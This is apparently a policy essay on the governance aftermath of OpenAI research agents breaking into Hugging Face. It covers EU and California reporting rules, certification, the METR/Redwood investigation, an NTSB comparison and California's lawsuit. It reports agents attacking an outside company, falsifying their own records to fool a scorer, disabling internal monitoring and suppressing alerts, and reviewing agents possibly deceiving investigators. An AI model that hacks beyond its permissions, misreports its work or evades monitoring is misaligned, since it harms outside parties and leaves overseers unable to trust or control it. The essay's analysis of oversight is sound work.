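The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this probably puts the break-in outside Europe's reporting rules. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its duty to report serious incidents applies to developers of models already on the market. The Next Web raised the same doubt in August.

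If that reading is right, the law misses the period when a developer knows least about its model and runs its most demanding tests.

There are two arguments for reading the Act more widely. First, signatories of the code, including OpenAI, agree to manage risks during development as well as after release. But the code is voluntary, and a court might not let it extend the Act. Second, METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. A regulator could argue that this small share is enough to bring the incident within the rules. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach, and no court has settled the question.

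SB 53 avoids this problem because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not anyone releases it. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

California's definition of a reportable incident is much narrower. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in more than 7% of the transcripts it studied, but these were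 small experiments, mostly meant to fool an automated scorer. California's rules may therefore not cover this event, although they do apply to the model. Europe's rules clearly cover this kind of event, but the model may fall outside them.

### Certificates and grades

A company can also invite outsiders to judge its process. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, including assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and regular management reviews. An outside certifier checks whether the company meets them. The US standards agency, NIST, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework the same year, with advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not offer a certificate for the framework.

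Certifiers check that a company has suitable procedures and follows them, but the company largely decides which activities the certificate covers and how much risk is acceptable. A certifier reviewing the alert of 27 June might have found that staff followed procedure, even though the evaluation continued. Lexington's airport had also passed its inspections before the Comair crash.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received ISO/IEC 42001 certification. A year later, it released models affected by an error that had exposed their chain of thought to scoring code. The certifier may never have been asked to look at that code, and a customer who saw the certificate would have had no way of knowing whether it was.

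Ratings cover more companies because they need less cooperation from them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators, and no company scored higher than C+. The governance section includes indicators such as a company's legal structure and whistleblowing policy. Reviewers rely on public documents and a questionnaire that companies may decline to answer.

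This evidence shows what a company promises more clearly than what it does. In the summer 2025 edition, OpenAI was the only developer that had published its full whistleblowing policy. A year later, three former employees accused it of firing them for speaking openly about safety, which OpenAI denies. Neither the policy nor the grade helps to establish who is right. A published policy is still useful, because employees and courts can compare the company's conduct with it.

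### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research went much further than a rating because the investigators read internal records. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August 2026. OpenAI had planned on two days, but twice invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

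OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI attested were unredacted. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and made inaccessible to its own researchers as well.

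To read every transcript in six days, each of the three people would have had to finish about 72 a day, or one every seven minutes in an eight-hour day, and many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. The team therefore relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR warned that these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, and that it could not rule out deliberate deception.

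OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100. The investigators could describe the terms of their access and say whether a redaction mattered, so readers can judge the redactions without seeing what was removed. They state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, nothing important to their conclusions was redacted.

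METR also disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders again. It acknowledged that this affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its substantive conclusions.

Under the EU code, an "independent external" assessor must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must reach conclusions free of the company's control. METR and Redwood Research meet part of that definition. They were unpaid and criticised what they found, but OpenAI decided what they could study and whether they could return.

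Critics think those terms gave OpenAI the credit for an independent investigation without much of the scrutiny. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked whether the company had restricted the investigators' access to information. The office also quoted an OpenAI employee who told Time that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while". The questions outside the investigators' scope included whether the break-in was part of a pattern.

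A company can also cite a narrow investigation instead of giving a fuller answer. When Representative Casar asked OpenAI for its logs, the company referred him to its own publications and to the METR and Redwood Research report. His office called the response insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs.

The critics are right about the investigation's scope, but it still corrected OpenAI's first account of its agents' goals, which nobody outside the company could have checked without access.

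### What an accident board can do

The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, does not need an invitation. Congress funds it and gives it legal powers over evidence.

| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | An NTSB investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The company agrees to it | The board |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on the questions | The board |
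| Access to evidence | Data and interviews that OpenAI provided | The board can enter premises, inspect records and equipment, and issue subpoenas |
| Role of the company | Supplied data and commented on drafts | Its engineers can help to gather facts but do not take part in the board's analysis |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The board publishes its report and usually much of the evidence, with some protection for trade secrets |
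| Remedies | Outside the scope | The board recommends changes but cannot order them |

The board also controls when participants speak publicly about an investigation. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, for releasing information about the crash without the board's approval. OpenAI, by contrast, published its account of the Hugging Face break-in on the same day the outside investigators published theirs, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand.

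Independent investigation takes time. The NTSB adopted its report on the Tempe crash 20 months after Herzberg's death, whereas METR and Redwood Research published their report 44 days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. An AI developer may replace its models several times in 20 months. But the NTSB released a preliminary report on the crash within about two months, and an AI investigator could do the same.

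Küsters points out that aviation investigators examine test flights as well as certified operations. An AI equivalent could therefore cover unreleased models from the start.

### Should independent investigations be compulsory?

The day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a more ambitious plan. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of agents' misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review these investigations. They could run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.

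These investigators could study the causes that the agreement with OpenAI left out. For example, if training had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles, the investigators could measure how often this happened and check whether the company's fix worked. METR's plan relies on companies' cooperation, so the investigators would still lack the NTSB's powers over a company that refused.

One objection is that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR had documented 44 incidents at several companies by May 2026. If each had needed three people for a month, the work would have taken 11 person-years. That is a good reason to reserve full investigations for the worst cases and start with a short report of basic facts, as METR suggests. The developer's share of the work is harder to reduce, because its staff have to explain the data while also repairing their systems.

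Companies also worry about exposing their training data and methods, which are among their most valuable secrets. A model that has attacked another company may also be dangerous to run again. Investigators at OpenAI read unredacted transcripts on the premises and published only a few extracts, which suggests a partial solution. Investigators could also run a dangerous model on the company's premises, using isolated machines. A law would still have to say who decides what counts as a genuine secret, because a company that decides alone can withhold facts that are merely embarrassing.

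Legal exposure is the most difficult objection. A developer that admits a mistake gives its opponents evidence, and its lawyers may advise it to look less closely next time. Under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but others can still use the facts. American law bars the NTSB's final reports from lawsuits for damages, though it allows the investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would let investigators draw frank conclusions without making the company immune.

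An investigation also depends on evidence surviving until it begins. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing incident reports do not contain enough information to understand what agents did. At OpenAI, most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and staff had cleared an earlier message board during a repair. The EU code asks signatories to track relevant information before anything goes wrong and to keep records of incidents for at least five years.

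Support for compulsory outside checks has grown since the summer. ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent audits because voluntary ones "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". OpenAI endorsed a plan for third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. California legislators have advanced a bill on independent verification organisations, as CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* reports.

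Reviewing a model before release is a different task from investigating an accident, and a country could require one without the other. A pre-release reviewer might never learn about an alert that staff dismissed during an internal test. For hazards in how a company works, the power to investigate serious incidents and near misses seems more valuable, provided it covers models that nobody outside the company has used.

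### California's suit against OpenAI

California has used older laws to challenge OpenAI's practices. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the legal grounds as unfair competition, which includes misleading the public, and public nuisance, which means interfering with rights a community shares.

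The complaint is mainly about how OpenAI operated. Bonta alleges that the company ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". The warnings from late May onwards are relevant evidence, though a court will have to allow for hindsight.

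OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The defence has some merit, since Anthropic's models also hacked outside companies. But if every laboratory had identified the problem, it is harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The improvements it made after July are also weak evidence of whether its earlier precautions were adequate.

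Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Other companies may conclude that they should publish less, a risk that the NTSB's legal protection is meant to reduce.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep some cases private. If the counts are comparable, the public knew about no more than a third of the cases, and the state learned of the rest within weeks of its subpoena.

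California is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Counting 80 incidents would bring the penalties to $400,000, while counting a million users who had read a misleading promise would bring them to $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a court order requiring it to change its practices. Such an order could turn some of the company's voluntary promises about monitoring and stopping work into legal duties.
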